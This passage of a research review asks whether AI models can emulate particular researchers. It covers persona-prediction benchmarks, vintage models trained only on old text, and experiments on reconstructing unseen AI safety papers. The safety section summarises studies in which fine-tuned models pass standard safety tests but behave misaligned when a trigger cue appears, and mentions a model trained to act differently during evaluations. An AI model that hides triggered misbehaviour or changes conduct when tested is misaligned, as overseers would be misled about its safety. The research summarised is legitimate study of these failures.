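| Base | Nothing | 3.64 | 3.48 | 3.22 |
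| Other | Two papers by random other researchers | 3.49 | 3.27 | 2.94 |
| Self | Two of the researcher's papers on earlier topics | 3.62 | 3.42 | 3.13 |
| SelfAkin | Two of the researcher's other papers on the latest topic | 3.72 | 3.59 | 3.44 |
| Leaky | The real paper's motivation and core idea | 3.99 | 3.86 | 3.63 |

All 19 models in the study did better when given the researcher's own earlier papers than when given a stranger's. But none did better with the researcher's papers than with no papers at all, and only GPT-3.5 did equally well, so the advantage over a stranger's papers doesn't by itself show that the models had learned something about the person. The prompt offers the earlier papers as inspiration, so a model may use them even when they don't fit the new problem. A stranger's papers fit even worse, which would explain why they lowered performance more.

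A test of an emulation therefore needs a control with no history as well as a matched-history control. Without the no-history control, a tester could conclude that a researcher's own record improves predictions when it only harms them less than a stranger's record does. The strangers in this study were also chosen at random rather than matched to the researcher, which makes them a weaker control.

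Giving the model the researcher's other papers on the latest topic raised the scores. Some of that gain may be leakage, because those papers can be newer than the test paper. A follow-up that describes the test paper's method, for example, would give away much of the answer. The Self condition has a milder version of the same flaw. The study orders topics by their average publication date, so a few papers on an "earlier" topic could be newer than the test paper.

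### What the human raters saw

Resemblance to one paper is a narrow measure, because a model could reason like the researcher and still reach a different solution. Gu and colleagues therefore had three senior doctoral students grade the outputs of two models, using one paper from each of the 100 researchers. An A means the output had no relation to the researcher's thinking, a B means it simply imitated earlier work, a C means it was a failed attempt at deeper simulation, and a D means it successfully transferred the researcher's way of thinking.

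| Model and condition | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B, earlier topics (Self) | 11% | 58% | 31% | 0% |
| GPT-5.1, earlier topics (Self) | 9% | 51% | 38% | 2% |
| Qwen3-235B, latest topic (SelfAkin) | 3% | 35% | 60% | 1% |
| GPT-5.1, latest topic (SelfAkin) | 3% | 26% | 67% | 4% |

One of the published examples illustrates imitation. The real paper, from 2023, tests whether a strong language model can teach a weaker one when it may explain only some of the questions. In its method, the teacher predicts how the student would answer with and without help, then explains the questions where help would make the most difference. The smaller Qwen3-8B was given two of the researcher's earlier papers, one on sentences containing words such as "and" or "or", and one on grading short answers. It proposed to build on the dataset from the first paper, reuse that paper's training method,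 and add the text features from the second.

GPT-5.1's prediction in its example was wrong but more sensible. The researcher's two earlier papers used the web as a free source of training data for resolving ambiguous phrases. Given the problem of detecting sentiment in tweets, GPT-5.1 proposed using hashtags and emoji as free labels, which is a reasonable extension of that work. The real paper instead describes a competition between research teams, with new collections of labelled messages, including sarcastic tweets. A reader of the two earlier papers would have had no reason to expect this.

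Two successes in 100 outputs are compatible with a true rate of up to about 7%. The raters agreed only moderately (Fleiss' κ of 0.43), and choosing between a C and a D is a matter of judgment. The published ratings also don't include the researchers' real solutions. If raters had given a D to only 30% of those, a rate of 2% would look less bad.

The study also has an automatic measure of thinking style, but it is hard to interpret. A language model scores each output on five qualities, such as whether it shares the researcher's assumptions and avoids methods the researcher dislikes. GPT-5.1's average across the five was 4.10 with a stranger's papers, 4.18 with no papers and 4.22 with the researcher's own. The score was already close to the top of the scale without any papers, so most of it must reflect ordinary good practice in AI research. The profile used for scoring also draws on the test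 paper itself, so the score is partly another measure of resemblance to that paper.

### Had the models already read the answers?

The models had probably trained on many of the test papers. The competition paper dates from 2014, more than a decade before GPT-5.1's release, and the paper on teaching weaker models appeared about two years before Qwen3. The 117 researchers outside the main experiments have papers from 2022 to 2024. Gu and colleagues split each career by topic and date, but they did not choose test papers from after the models' training cutoffs. Their test is therefore a temporal holdout only with respect to the papers in the prompt, and the base model could have trained on all the others.

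Leakage should make the task easier, so it can't explain why the raters found so few successes. GPT-5.1 did not reproduce a paper that had been public for over ten years, even when given the opening of that paper's introduction. Leakage does make the other main finding, that a researcher's own papers did not improve predictions, less certain. If a model has partly memorized the real solution, it may score well without the researcher's earlier papers, which leaves less room for them to improve its score. A repeat with papers from after the cutoff could find a larger benefit.

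Training a model on the researcher's papers, instead of placing two of them in the prompt, made little difference. Gu and colleagues trained a separate low-rank adaptation for each researcher. Llama's resemblance score was 3.21 with this training and 3.22 without it, and Qwen3-8B's was 3.43 with it and 3.41 without. They also trained each model on all the researchers' papers together, using a written profile to indicate which researcher to imitate. The outputs then shared more words with the real papers, but what they proposed was less similar, and the resemblance scores fell to 3.03 for Llama and 2.99 for Qwen3-8B.

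A more elaborate prompting method raised Qwen3-8B's score from 3.41 to 3.64 but hardly changed Llama's. The method drafts a solution, searches the researcher's earlier papers for relevant details, and rewrites the draft to fit a profile of the researcher. Nobody ran it with a stranger's papers, so the improvement may come from the extra rounds of revision. The profile also covers the same five qualities that the automatic judge scores, so the large gains on those qualities are unsurprising.

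### Why a record can predict reading but not reasoning

These findings are compatible because the tests supply different amounts of the answer. A correct prediction of a paper has to get both the problem and the approach right:

P(problem and approach) = P(problem) × P(approach, given the problem).

Suppose a general model assigns a probability of 1% to the right problem and, when given that problem, 20% to the right approach. The probability of getting both is 0.2%. Suppose adding the researcher's record raises the probability for the problem to 10% but the probability for the approach only to 22%. The probability of getting both is then 2.2%, an elevenfold improvement that comes almost entirely from better predicting what the researcher works on. A test that supplies the problem would measure only the change from 20% to 22%, which it could easily miss with 100 cases.

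Pandey and colleagues supply nothing about the next paper, so their methods benefit fully from knowing the researcher's subject. Gu and colleagues supply the next paper's background, which largely determines the research problem before the model uses the researcher's record. *PreScience* supplies the next paper's main references, and in that test too, the researchers' earlier papers added very little. A record may be most useful for predicting what the next paper is about, which the last two tests reveal to the model.

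A researcher's reading list also doesn't determine most of their reasoning. Two alignment researchers might both read a paper claiming that a monitoring method catches most attempts at deception. One might build a larger version of the method, while the other argues that a more capable model would evade it. If both cite the paper, a test based on references would give full credit to an emulation that predicted the citation but got the researcher's opinion backwards.

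It is less clear why the models did so badly at the reasoning itself, but the record may not contain enough of it. Researchers write introductions after the work is finished, and Gu and colleagues acknowledge that discussion, revision and a field's conventions shape the text. The survey in *MUSES* supports this explanation, because the papers seldom showed which works had inspired them. Researchers also leave most failed attempts and abandoned ideas unpublished, although these would reveal a lot about how a person chooses between approaches.

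Alternatively, the record may contain the reasoning, and the models may have failed to use it. The prompts included only two papers, a small part of a career, and each researcher's separate model had 8 billion parameters and perhaps a dozen introductions to learn from. A current frontier model could read everything the person had written, including reviews, talks and forum arguments, and might find patterns that these models missed.

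A tester could separate the two explanations by giving the same papers to human experts who don't know the researcher and asking them to predict the researcher's approach to the new problem. If the experts did clearly better with the researcher's papers than with a matched researcher's, the papers must contain information that the models are failing to extract. If the papers helped the experts no more than they helped the models, a better model would probably not be enough, and the emulation would need material that the researcher never published.

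## What have models trained only on old texts been able to anticipate?

Gu and colleagues tested models on papers that were probably in the models' training data. A vintage model, which is trained only on old texts, largely avoids this problem, because no text from before 1931 describes a discovery made in 1940. So far, vintage models have anticipated very little. They are too weak for their failures to mean much, and their few successes are in doubt because some later knowledge got into their training text.

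### The relativity test

At an AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026, Demis Hassabis proposed training a model only on knowledge up to 1911 and testing whether it could arrive at general relativity, the theory of gravity that Einstein completed in 1915. The Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO* quotes him as saying that success would amount to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with the full range of human mental abilities. In earlier remarks, reproduced in the forum post *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what's still needed*, he asked whether a system could come up with relativity from the information Einstein had, and thought that current systems were still far from it.

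Old physics is hard to collect in bulk. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes TypewriterLM, whose cutoff is close to the one Hassabis chose. Its corpus contains 54 billion tokens of English text, almost all from library books. A collection of scientific papers contributes 70 million tokens, or 0.13%. Einstein and Planck published in German and Poincaré mostly in French, so the corpus would contain much of their work only as described by others.

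### How Levine and colleagues built talkie

The largest vintage model, talkie, has a later cutoff and more training text. Levine and colleagues trained its 13 billion parameters on 260 billion tokens of mostly English text from books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. They used only works published before 1931 because American copyright on those works has expired.

All of this text came from scans of paper. With the same amount of computing, a model trained on ordinary machine transcriptions achieved 30% of the performance of one trained on human transcriptions of the same texts. Simple cleaning raised the figure to 70%. Newer transcription systems make fewer mistakes, but they use modern language models and sometimes insert modern facts into their transcriptions of old pages.

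To turn talkie into a chat model, the team first trained it on questions and answers drawn from etiquette manuals, cookbooks, encyclopedias and similar works. In the next stage, Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded talkie's replies, and talkie's average score for following instructions rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5. The last stage used conversations between talkie and Claude Opus 4.6. Training with modern models can introduce modern habits even if it doesn't introduce modern facts. For example, an earlier version with 7 billion parameters wrote in listicles after the graded stage.

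Modern facts got in through the training text. The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* gives the example of a 1925 book whose 1960 edition has a new preface. The team filtered out documents containing phrases that would be out of place before 1931, but the smaller version could still state facts about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and the New Deal. The 13-billion-parameter version can also give some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany.

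Luo and colleagues found that their model had learned about the 1964 Civil Rights Act, and they traced the leak to a dating error in library records. The recorded date for a journal may be the year the series began, so a filter for text from before 1913 can let in a volume from the 1960s. This error is a particular risk for the relativity test, because physics journals run for decades under one title and contain the papers that the tester must exclude.

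Luo and colleagues also checked talkie by describing historical events to its chat version and asking what each one was and when it happened. For 719 events from before its cutoff, talkie gave the right year and some correct further information 34.5% of the time. It did so for none of the 1,025 later events, and it succeeded on only about nine of them when the year didn't have to be right. By this measure talkie has almost no leakage, although its developers had already found some. Since talkie failed to recall about two-thirds of the earlier events, it may also have picked up later facts that a single question doesn't bring out.

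### Surprise and foresight

The developers' first measurement of how talkie handles the future used nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events from the *New York Times*. They calculated how unlikely each description was under the model. The measure is closely related to perplexity but averages over bytes of text instead of tokens, so it can be used to compare models that split words differently.

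Surprise rose after 1930, most of all for events of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off.

*Lüshi-1840* (2026), which reports on a classical Chinese model with an 1840 cutoff, notes that a rise like this should be compared with results from a control model, since descriptions of later events might simply be harder to predict. Luo and colleagues made that comparison using 2,344 events from Wikipedia. Surprise rose around the cutoffs for the vintage models but stayed flat or fell slightly for Meta's Llama 3.1.

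The rise therefore reflects gaps in the vintage models' training data, so it helps check a cutoff but doesn't measure foresight. Some of the rise may also come from new words such as "Sputnik". To measure foresight, a tester could pair each real event with a plausible one that never happened, describe both in equally old-fashioned words, and see which description the model assigns a higher probability.

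In conversation, talkie mostly repeats the forecasts in its sources. The Decoder reports that it described 2026 as a world of steamships and railways, with a billion people in Europe. It called a second world war unlikely, but named China and Japan as a possible flashpoint. Japan did invade Manchuria in September 1931, but talkie's training data included some text from after the Second World War, and nobody can tell whether that text contributed to the warning. The wrong answer about the war does not show that the model was unaffected by later text, because it had picked up details of that same war.

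A programming test gives somewhat better evidence that vintage models can handle something new. Levine and colleagues gave a series of these models a few example functions in Python, a modern programming language, and asked them to write new ones. A problem counted as solved if any of 100 attempts was right. The vintage models did far worse than models trained on the web but improved slowly with size. Every correct solution was a single simple line or a small change to an example. Given a function that encoded a message by shifting each letter forward, talkie wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus.

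### How weak these models are

The team trained a "modern twin" of talkie on web pages, with the same design and amount of computing, to separate the effect of old text from the effect of size. The twin scored higher on average in standard tests. Removing questions that made no sense in 1930 roughly halved the gap, and the two were close on language understanding and arithmetic. The twin would also be useful in a relativity test, because its training text presumably covers relativity. If it also failed to derive the theory from the physics of 1911, talkie's failure would show only that models of this size can't do it.

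On everyday common sense, Luo and colleagues measured 49.8% for talkie and 48.8% for GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model with about an eighth as many parameters. On the harder school-science questions, talkie scored 35.6% and GPT-2 XL scored 28.2%. A vintage model's knowledge of its own period is also poor by current standards. In *Chronologic* (2026), a benchmark on representing the past, talkie's chat version scored 22.6 on knowledge questions, while Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 98.2.

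Levine and colleagues planned to release a much larger model, at the level of GPT-3 (2020), in the summer of 2026, but it does not seem to have appeared. The project's release page, talkie-lm, listed only 13-billion-parameter models in June. *Chronologic* still used the same talkie model in September, and *Lüshi-1840*, which reviews other vintage models, mentions no successor in October. Levine's team estimates that it could collect well over a trillion tokens of historical text, enough for a model similar to the original ChatGPT.

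### Physics from before 1900

Michael Hla, an independent AI researcher, has come closest to running the relativity test, with a model called Machina Mirabilis, or GPT-1900. It has 3.29 billion parameters and a cutoff of 1900. According to Zhang Jiaxin (2026), *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破*, a Chinese news report on a feature in *Nature*, Hla tried to get quantum mechanics and both theories of relativity out of the model. He prompted it with observations such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal, and with Einstein's thought experiment about a person in an elevator, which helped lead to general relativity.

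In one answer about the photoelectric effect, the model described light as breaking up into many independent pulses, which is close to the light quanta Einstein proposed in 1905. But it mostly failed, producing plausible phrases in the style of old physics books without working out how the phenomena were related.

Even the good answer is only part of the explanation. Einstein also tied the energy *E* of each quantum to the light's frequency ν, through

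*E* = *h*ν,

where *h* is Planck's constant. This explains why dim violet light can free electrons from a metal when bright red light can't. Without it, the idea of separate pulses resembles Newton's much older theory that light consists of particles, which a model trained on nineteenth-century books would have met many times.

Hla's way of judging the answers makes them harder to interpret. *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, the published description of one version, reports a "physics eval score" of 0.58 on problems where experiments contradict nineteenth-century physics. Readers can't tell from that score how close any answer came to quantum theory. The released copy was also taken from the point in training where the score was highest, so the same evaluation helped to choose the model. The training rewarded the model for reasoning about why the old physics fails, whereas a physicist in 1900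 had to decide whether an odd result meant that the theory was wrong or that somebody had made a mistake.

If a person reads many answers and picks the best, their knowledge of physics affects the result. Suppose each answer has a 1% chance of resembling the idea of light quanta by luck. Among 300 answers, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%. A fairer test would have the model choose its best answer before anyone compared it with later physics.

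Leakage is also possible here. According to *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, the 22 billion tokens used to train Hla's standard base model include some text from after 1900. He also trained a cleaner base model, but the version that scored 0.58 seems to start from the standard one. Luo and colleagues note that GPT-1900 learned to follow instructions from answers that a modern language model wrote freely.

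The model was also very weak, scoring 23.9% on the harder school-science questions, about what guessing would give. Its cutoff made the task harder, because Einstein built on energy quanta, which Planck introduced only at the end of 1900. Hla's later model, *GPT-1905*, is the same size but was trained on about 40 billion tokens of text, including Planck's early work and Lorentz's theory of the electron, so its training data covers much more of the physics Einstein started from.

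Hiding the names in a test does not make a modern model a substitute for one trained only on old texts. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) gave a 20-billion-parameter model pairs of competing explanations from five scientific episodes, two of them invented, and asked which one reinterpreted the existing theory. Accuracy fell from 87% with the real names to 48%, no better than guessing, when every name was replaced. The exception was Einstein against Lorentz, which the model got right every time in both conditions. It may have recognised such a famous episode without the names, which would make relativity a particularly bad subject for this kind of test.

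### Zahavy's argument

A model much larger than talkie might still fail if Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind is right. In *LLMs can't jump* (2026), he argues that language models are good at deduction (applying known rules) and induction (finding rules that fit many examples), but that general relativity required abduction (inventing an explanation for something surprising).

Einstein had almost no data from which to infer general relativity by induction. Experiments had confirmed to about one part in a billion that gravity accelerates all bodies equally, as Newton's theory assumed. The one known anomaly was a slight drift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers blamed on an undiscovered planet called Vulcan. A system that learns by reducing its errors would have had very few to reduce, and adding a planet would have been a simpler way to explain Mercury's drift than curving space and time.

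Zahavy argues that a language model couldn't come up with the equivalence principle, the idea that the local effects of gravity and acceleration are the same. Einstein reached it in 1907 by imagining someone falling from a roof, who would feel no gravity. Zahavy thinks this step depended on a physical sense of falling that a language model lacks, and suggests giving AI simulated worlds in which it can experiment. He concedes that a modern language model could plausibly derive general relativity if given this principle and Einstein's other assumptions, and that it might even have caught the error that held Einstein up for two years.

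His history is more convincing than his conclusion. Einstein may have needed to imagine falling, but that doesn't prove that bodily experience is necessary to discover the principle. Old books also contain many descriptions of what falling feels like.

If the equivalence principle was the hard part, 1911 is too late a cutoff. Einstein included the idea in a review article he wrote in 1907, so a good corpus of German physics up to 1911 would contain it. The test would then mostly cover work that Zahavy thinks a language model could do. Hla's elevator prompt also supplies the idea. His model failed even with that hint, at a stage where Zahavy expects a capable model to succeed, so its failure doesn't support Zahavy's claim.

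Better support comes from an experiment by Sendhil Mullainathan of MIT and his colleagues, which both Zahavy and Zhang Jiaxin mention. They trained a model on simulated planetary systems that all obeyed Newton's law of gravity, and it produced a different wrong law for each system. But this was a specialised model of orbits with no access to physics books, so it is uncertain how far the result applies to a language model.

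Shalyt, Regev and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?*, agree that AI has not yet produced a new physical principle or mathematical framework, but they see no fundamental limit on its creativity. They think producing new ideas is much easier than judging which ones deserve years of work. Great physicists make this judgment by a "gut feeling" that they seldom write down, so models have little to learn it from. Training also pushes models towards the consensus of a field, and a revolutionary idea looks wrong from within the field. This explanation raises a different problem for emulation than Zahavy's does, because a researcher's papers would omit the judgment that a developer most wants to copy.

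### Mathematics in 2026

AI has meanwhile solved previously unsolved problems. Shalyt and colleagues cite an OpenAI model's disproof of Paul Erdős's unit-distance conjecture, which combined techniques from two fields of mathematics. They also cite Anthropic's Fable, which produced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. Mathematicians at first found the counterexample opaque but later explained it in geometric terms.

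These results are better evidence about new problems than any rediscovery, because a model can't have memorised a proof that didn't exist. They also make it unwise to infer a general limit from talkie or GPT-1900. In 2019, nobody could have told from GPT-2 XL's mistakes in school science whether an AI model would ever disprove one of Erdős's conjectures, and talkie is only slightly better than GPT-2 XL at school science questions.

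They don't refute Zahavy, though, because he limits his proposal to the physical sciences and says the jump may take another form in mathematics. In the unit-distance case, Erdős had also supplied the question, and mathematicians could check the answer. Einstein had to decide for himself that Newton's successful theory needed replacing, and the decisive observations of starlight came years after he finished. Shalyt and colleagues make a similar distinction about Lean, a language in which a computer checks proofs. Lean is designed to establish that a conclusion follows from fixed axioms, not to detect that the axioms need replacing.

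But the distinction between deriving and inventing is less sharp than it must be for Zahavy's argument to hold. Zhang Jiaxin reports that Mullainathan considers the Erdős disproof a real conceptual advance because the AI introduced small new abstractions instead of only searching through possibilities. Mullainathan adds that the disproof, unlike Einstein's leap, still combined ideas already in the mathematical literature.

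The relativity test won't work on a frontier model because its training data includes the answer, and there may never be enough old text to train a model of similar ability without it. Shalyt and colleagues suggest an alternative that avoids this shortage, in which an AI is given an artificial world with hidden laws and tries to invent a simple theory of that world. This would test Zahavy's claim on the strongest models available, but it wouldn't show whether a model resembles a particular scientist.

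### Would it be Einstein?

Suppose that a clean model did arrive at relativity. This would show that the theory was within reach of the earlier literature, but other people were close to some of the same results. Asimov Press' *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* recounts how Hendrik Lorentz explained the failure to detect the ether, the medium that was supposed to carry light, by proposing that objects shrink as they move through it. The formula for time in special relativity,

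*t*′ = (*t* − *vx*/*c*²) / √(1 − *v*²/*c*²),

also predates Einstein's theory. Here *t* and *x* are the time and position of an event for one observer, *t*′ is its time for another who moves at speed *v*, and *c* is the speed of light. According to Zahavy, earlier physicists such as Poincaré called *t*′ a "fictitious time", while Einstein took it to be time itself.

A test that checked only for the formula couldn't distinguish an emulation of Einstein from one of Poincaré. The prediction is evidence about Einstein only if it includes the interpretation and if emulations built from Lorentz's and Poincaré's papers miss it. Lorentz and Poincaré would make excellent matched-history controls because they worked on the same problem as Einstein with much the same mathematics.

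The mistakes made on the way to general relativity are more revealing than the final equations. By 1913 the mathematician Marcel Grossmann, working with Einstein, had found an almost correct expression for the curvature of space and time. They rejected it because they wrongly thought it disagreed with Newton's theory for weak gravity. They published worse equations instead, which Einstein defended until 1915. By then David Hilbert was competing with him to find the correct ones.

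A faithful emulation with a cutoff at the end of 1912 should therefore tend to make the same mistake Einstein did. A model that went straight to the correct equations would be doing better physics than Einstein did in 1913, but it would be emulating him less accurately. It would pass Hassabis's test and fail a temporal holdout on Einstein's next paper.

The earlier record may contain some of what set Einstein apart, since his work of 1905 already shows his dislike of giving any state of motion a special status. The Ruffian, a newsletter by Ian Leslie, describes such convictions as guiding a scientist's search when the data don't. Its example is Michael Faraday, whose religious belief in an orderly creation led him to expect a unity among the forces of nature.

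*How are Scientific Concepts Birthed?* (2025) encodes parts of Einstein's taste and style of discovery as explicit rules in a formal system. It proposes encoding other strategies in the same way, such as John Wheeler's habit of pushing an accepted theory to its ultimate consequences. Swapping one scientist's rules for another's while keeping the physics fixed would isolate the scientist's contribution. But anyone who writes Einstein's rules today knows which of his preferences led to successful theories, so a holdout test would have to derive the rules only from what he had written by the cutoff.

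## Can models reconstruct AI safety research they have not seen?

Today's models have all read about relativity, but not papers published after their training ended. Two experiments from August 2026 used recent AI safety research, the kind of work people want an emulated alignment researcher to do. In the first, models guessed about half of the follow-up experiments in three papers and very few in a fourth. In the second, models had to pick the research proposal that an experienced researcher preferred, and most did no better than chance. Neither experiment tested whether models could predict one person's later choices.

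### Guessing the hidden experiments

The first experiment, posted on the forum LessWrong, tested whether models could "autocomplete" a safety paper from its primary finding. Claude Opus 4.8 divided each of four papers into claims. One was the primary finding, and the rest were supporting experiments that check it or exploratory ones that investigate why it happens. Opus then removed every claim except the primary finding and edited the abstract, introduction and appendix so that they didn't reveal the others.

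Seven models read what was left and proposed between 4 and 64 missing experiments. For each one, they stated what they would change, what they would measure and what the result would show. Opus 4.8 also did the claim matching. A proposal counted only if it varied the same thing as a hidden experiment and measured it in a comparable way. The outcome it predicted did not affect the score.

The table gives the results for 64 proposals, averaged over four runs.

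| Paper | Hidden claims | Average recovered, weakest to strongest model | Recovered by at least one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model Spec Midtraining | 8 | 2.5–6.5 | 8 |
| Prefill Awareness | 12 | 5.0–8.8 | 10 |
| Alignment Pretraining | 9 | 2.8–5.2 | 7 |
| Conditional Misalignment | 7 | 1.2–2.0 | 2 |

The last column is a lenient test, because one match among 1,792 proposals per paper is enough (seven models, four runs each, 64 proposals per run). For Alignment Pretraining, the count excludes two models that the author suspected of having memorised the paper. The results for four proposals are a stricter test. On Prefill Awareness, which studies whether models notice that somebody else wrote part of their reply, Sonnet 4.6 recovered 3.2 claims on average with four proposals, so at least 80% of its guesses were right. On Conditional Misalignment, the best model, Fable 5, recovered one.

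More capable models did not reliably do better. Sonnet 4.6 beat the newer Fable 5 on all four papers at 64 proposals, but the gaps were small relative to the variation between runs. GPT-5.5 recovered the most exploratory claims, averaging 4.2 of the 8, compared with 2.0 for Fable 5 and 1.0 for Opus 4.8. A strong model can score lower here by proposing good experiments that the researchers never ran.

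The post's main conclusion is that the share of claims recovered varied more across papers (standard deviation 0.158) than across models (0.112). This result depends on one paper, Conditional Misalignment. Averaged over the seven models, the share was 22% for that paper and 54%, 52% and 45% for the first three. Among those three alone, the share varied more across models than across papers.

### The paper that resisted

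Conditional Misalignment follows up on emergent misalignment, an earlier finding that training GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code made it give misaligned answers to about 20% of unrelated questions. The newer paper mixes harmful examples with harmless ones, such as recipes for poisonous fish dishes among ordinary recipes. Models trained on the mixture passed the usual safety questions but gave misaligned answers when a prompt mentioned fish or the sea.

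The models in the autocomplete experiment recovered two of the seven hidden claims, one about varying the proportion of harmful examples and one about whether further safety training removes the trigger. Both were obvious next steps. The five they missed concern inoculation prompting, in which developers add an instruction requesting the bad behaviour to the training examples, such as "You are an evil assistant". The model should then learn to misbehave only when it sees that instruction. The paper reports that a model trained this way passes a standard safety test but still misbehaves when a prompt contains the right cue.

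No model made the connection, but some of their other proposals were sensible. Opus 4.8 suggested making the prompts gradually less related to fish, to see whether the misbehaviour fades or stops suddenly. GPT-5.5 suggested reversing the recipes, so that the fish dishes were safe and the others poisonous. Both proposals scored zero.

The result of two out of seven overstates the failure, because all five missed claims concern one idea, inoculation. Counting them as one claim would make the result two out of three. The division into claims is also somewhat arbitrary. GPT-5.5 divided the same papers into 1.2 to 1.5 times as many claims as Opus 4.8 did.

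The instructions may also have discouraged the models from making the connection. They asked for controls, generalisations and explanations based on the paper's models, datasets and methods, and the visible text no longer mentioned inoculation prompting. To test this, the author left one of the five inoculation claims visible to GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5. In about a quarter of the 35 runs, the models proposed the most similar remaining claim. Only Fable 5 proposed a second, and no model proposed the other two. The instructions can't be the whole explanation, since the models still missed most of the remaining claims after seeing the connection.

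The paper that the models failed to reconstruct is the most useful of the four for testing an emulation. If general models can guess an experiment from the main finding alone, a researcher's record can add little. The researchers chose inoculation prompting, and their earlier papers, notes or talks might have shown an interest in it, but the models were given none of that material. A tester could rerun the reconstruction test with one researcher's record and a matched-history control, to see whether only the researcher's own record leads a model to inoculation prompting.

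A commenter on the post, who was developing a similar test, concentrated on experiments that more or less "have to be run" to check a claim, because it is hard to grade a model for choosing a different direction from the researchers when many were reasonable. This restriction makes the test of competence fairer, but it leaves out most of the decisions that distinguish one competent researcher from another.

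### Had the models memorised the papers?

The author checked for leakage by showing each model the masked paper and asking whether it recognised the paper or could recall the missing experiments. The check was positive for two of the 28 combinations of model and paper: Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6, both on Alignment Pretraining.

The commenter pointed out that Haiku 4.5 came out in October 2025, two months before that paper. Sonnet 4.6 had a reported cutoff of May 2025. Reported cutoffs can be wrong, but a model can't remember a paper that didn't exist when it was released, so at least the Haiku result had to be false. It was also strange that two weaker models seemed to remember the paper when Fable 5 didn't. The author accepted the correction and suggested that weaker models may be more likely to invent memories.

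Asking a model whether it recognises a text is a poor way to find out if it has seen the text before, because the model can make up a convincing answer from the text itself. The masked paper still described the main finding, the models and the methods. A model that seems to recall a missing experiment may have guessed it from these details, which is the ability the test was supposed to measure. A denial is also weak evidence, since models can use information without mentioning it.

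The author then gave each model only a paper's title and asked for the authors' surnames. No model named any of Alignment Pretraining's six authors, but Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 each named four of Conditional Misalignment's five. The same four people had worked on the emergent misalignment paper of February 2025, which all the models could have read, so naming them does not show that the models had memorised the later paper. The fifth author, whom all three models missed, was the only new member of the team. On the other two papers, the only correct surnames were Li and Wang, which are common enough to guess.

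The commenter proposed giving a model the paper's title and authors and asking for as many details as possible. Asking the same of a model whose training certainly ended before the paper appeared would show how much a model could guess. He had already questioned Fable 5 informally, and it offered only plausible guesses about Alignment Pretraining. But it knew details of an earlier paper of his, including a habit he had trained a model to show only during evaluations. He and the author agreed that memorisation probably hadn't affected the results. He was more worried about the small number of papers and about whether the prompts had brought out the models' full ability.

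### Choosing between proposals

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can tell which safety research projects are worth doing, something that predicting experiments doesn't show. Models had to choose between two research proposals. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in response to 45 research questions, and it had inferred most of the questions from real proposals by safety researchers. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience then scored the proposals from 1 to 5. Four of them scored each proposal alone, then discussed it in pairs and revised their scores.

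At first, when one researcher preferred one of two proposals written for the same question, other researchers agreed only 53% of the time. After the discussions, agreement rose to 68% for judgments that a researcher had marked as strongly confident. Baig and colleagues built their benchmark from confident judgments in which the two scores differed by at least two points. This left 92 pairs, and the correct answer for each is one researcher's preference.

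To estimate how well a person would do, the team compared these answers with scores from researchers who hadn't discussed the proposals with that person. The answers and scores agreed 77% of the time. The 19 models scored between about 41% and 60%, and Fable 5 scored highest.

With 92 pairs, a model that guesses has a standard error of

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 92) ≈ 5.2 percentage points,

so anything between about 40% and 60% is compatible with guessing. Fable 5 is just above that range. All the other models, including late releases such as Opus 5 and Kimi K3, are within it. If all 19 models had guessed independently, the chance that at least one would do this well is about 36%. The pairs also reuse the same 50 proposals, which makes the real uncertainty larger. In Fable 5's favour, its accuracy rose from 48% to 60% as it spent more effort on reasoning, and it improved in much the same way when it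 scored one proposal at a time. The gap between the models and the researchers is much clearer than any ranking of the models.

Some of the errors have identifiable causes. Swapping the order of the two proposals changed a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question it was written for, despite instructions not to. Removing the question raised accuracy by 17 points on pairs written for the same question, but there were only 18 such pairs, so the gain was about three more correct judgments.

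A commenter on the forum version of *TASTE* objected that neither side had a fair chance. The researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, and the models wrote fairly little and couldn't search the web. The objection is reasonable, and more time might well change the researchers' preferences. But it doesn't explain the gap between the models and the researchers, because even with so little time, the researchers agreed with one another much more often than the models agreed with them.

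### Why other tests favour the models

Models do far better on questions that an experiment can settle. Chen and colleagues had AI agents and 28 experienced researchers devise ways of reducing measurable alignment failures. The researchers had up to eight hours each, and the agents' best methods beat theirs. Starting the agents from the researchers' ideas didn't help.

Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, found a similar result for experiment design, using eight open-ended AI research tasks in which a model decides which experiments to run and a separate coding agent carries them out. The best model, Opus 5.5, used experimental computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human attempts (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). The test doesn't measure the ability to choose an interesting problem, which Sherburn lists as another part of research taste, because the problem is fixed in advance.

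Choosing research questions may be harder for models than designing studies. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) compared models' research with the published work of one leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies than the published ones but mostly failed to choose better questions. The comparison measured whether the models' work was better than the scholar's, not whether it was similar.

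### Disagreements an emulation would have to reproduce

*TASTE* also has a limitation as a guide to emulation that more pairs wouldn't fix. Baig and colleagues kept only confident judgments with a large difference in scores, which removed many of the cases where researchers disagree. This makes sense for a test of general expert judgment, but an emulation of one researcher has to predict that researcher's judgment in those cases, because a model of the average expert would do just as well on the other pairs.

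The recorded discussions suggest that some of the disagreement reflects lasting differences between people. In 23% of cases, the researchers had different expectations about the facts, such as how well a technique would carry over to new situations. In another 21%, they weighed importance, novelty and ease of execution differently. An emulation might learn such views from a person's papers, but it could not learn to predict the 17% of disagreements that arose because somebody had misread the proposal.

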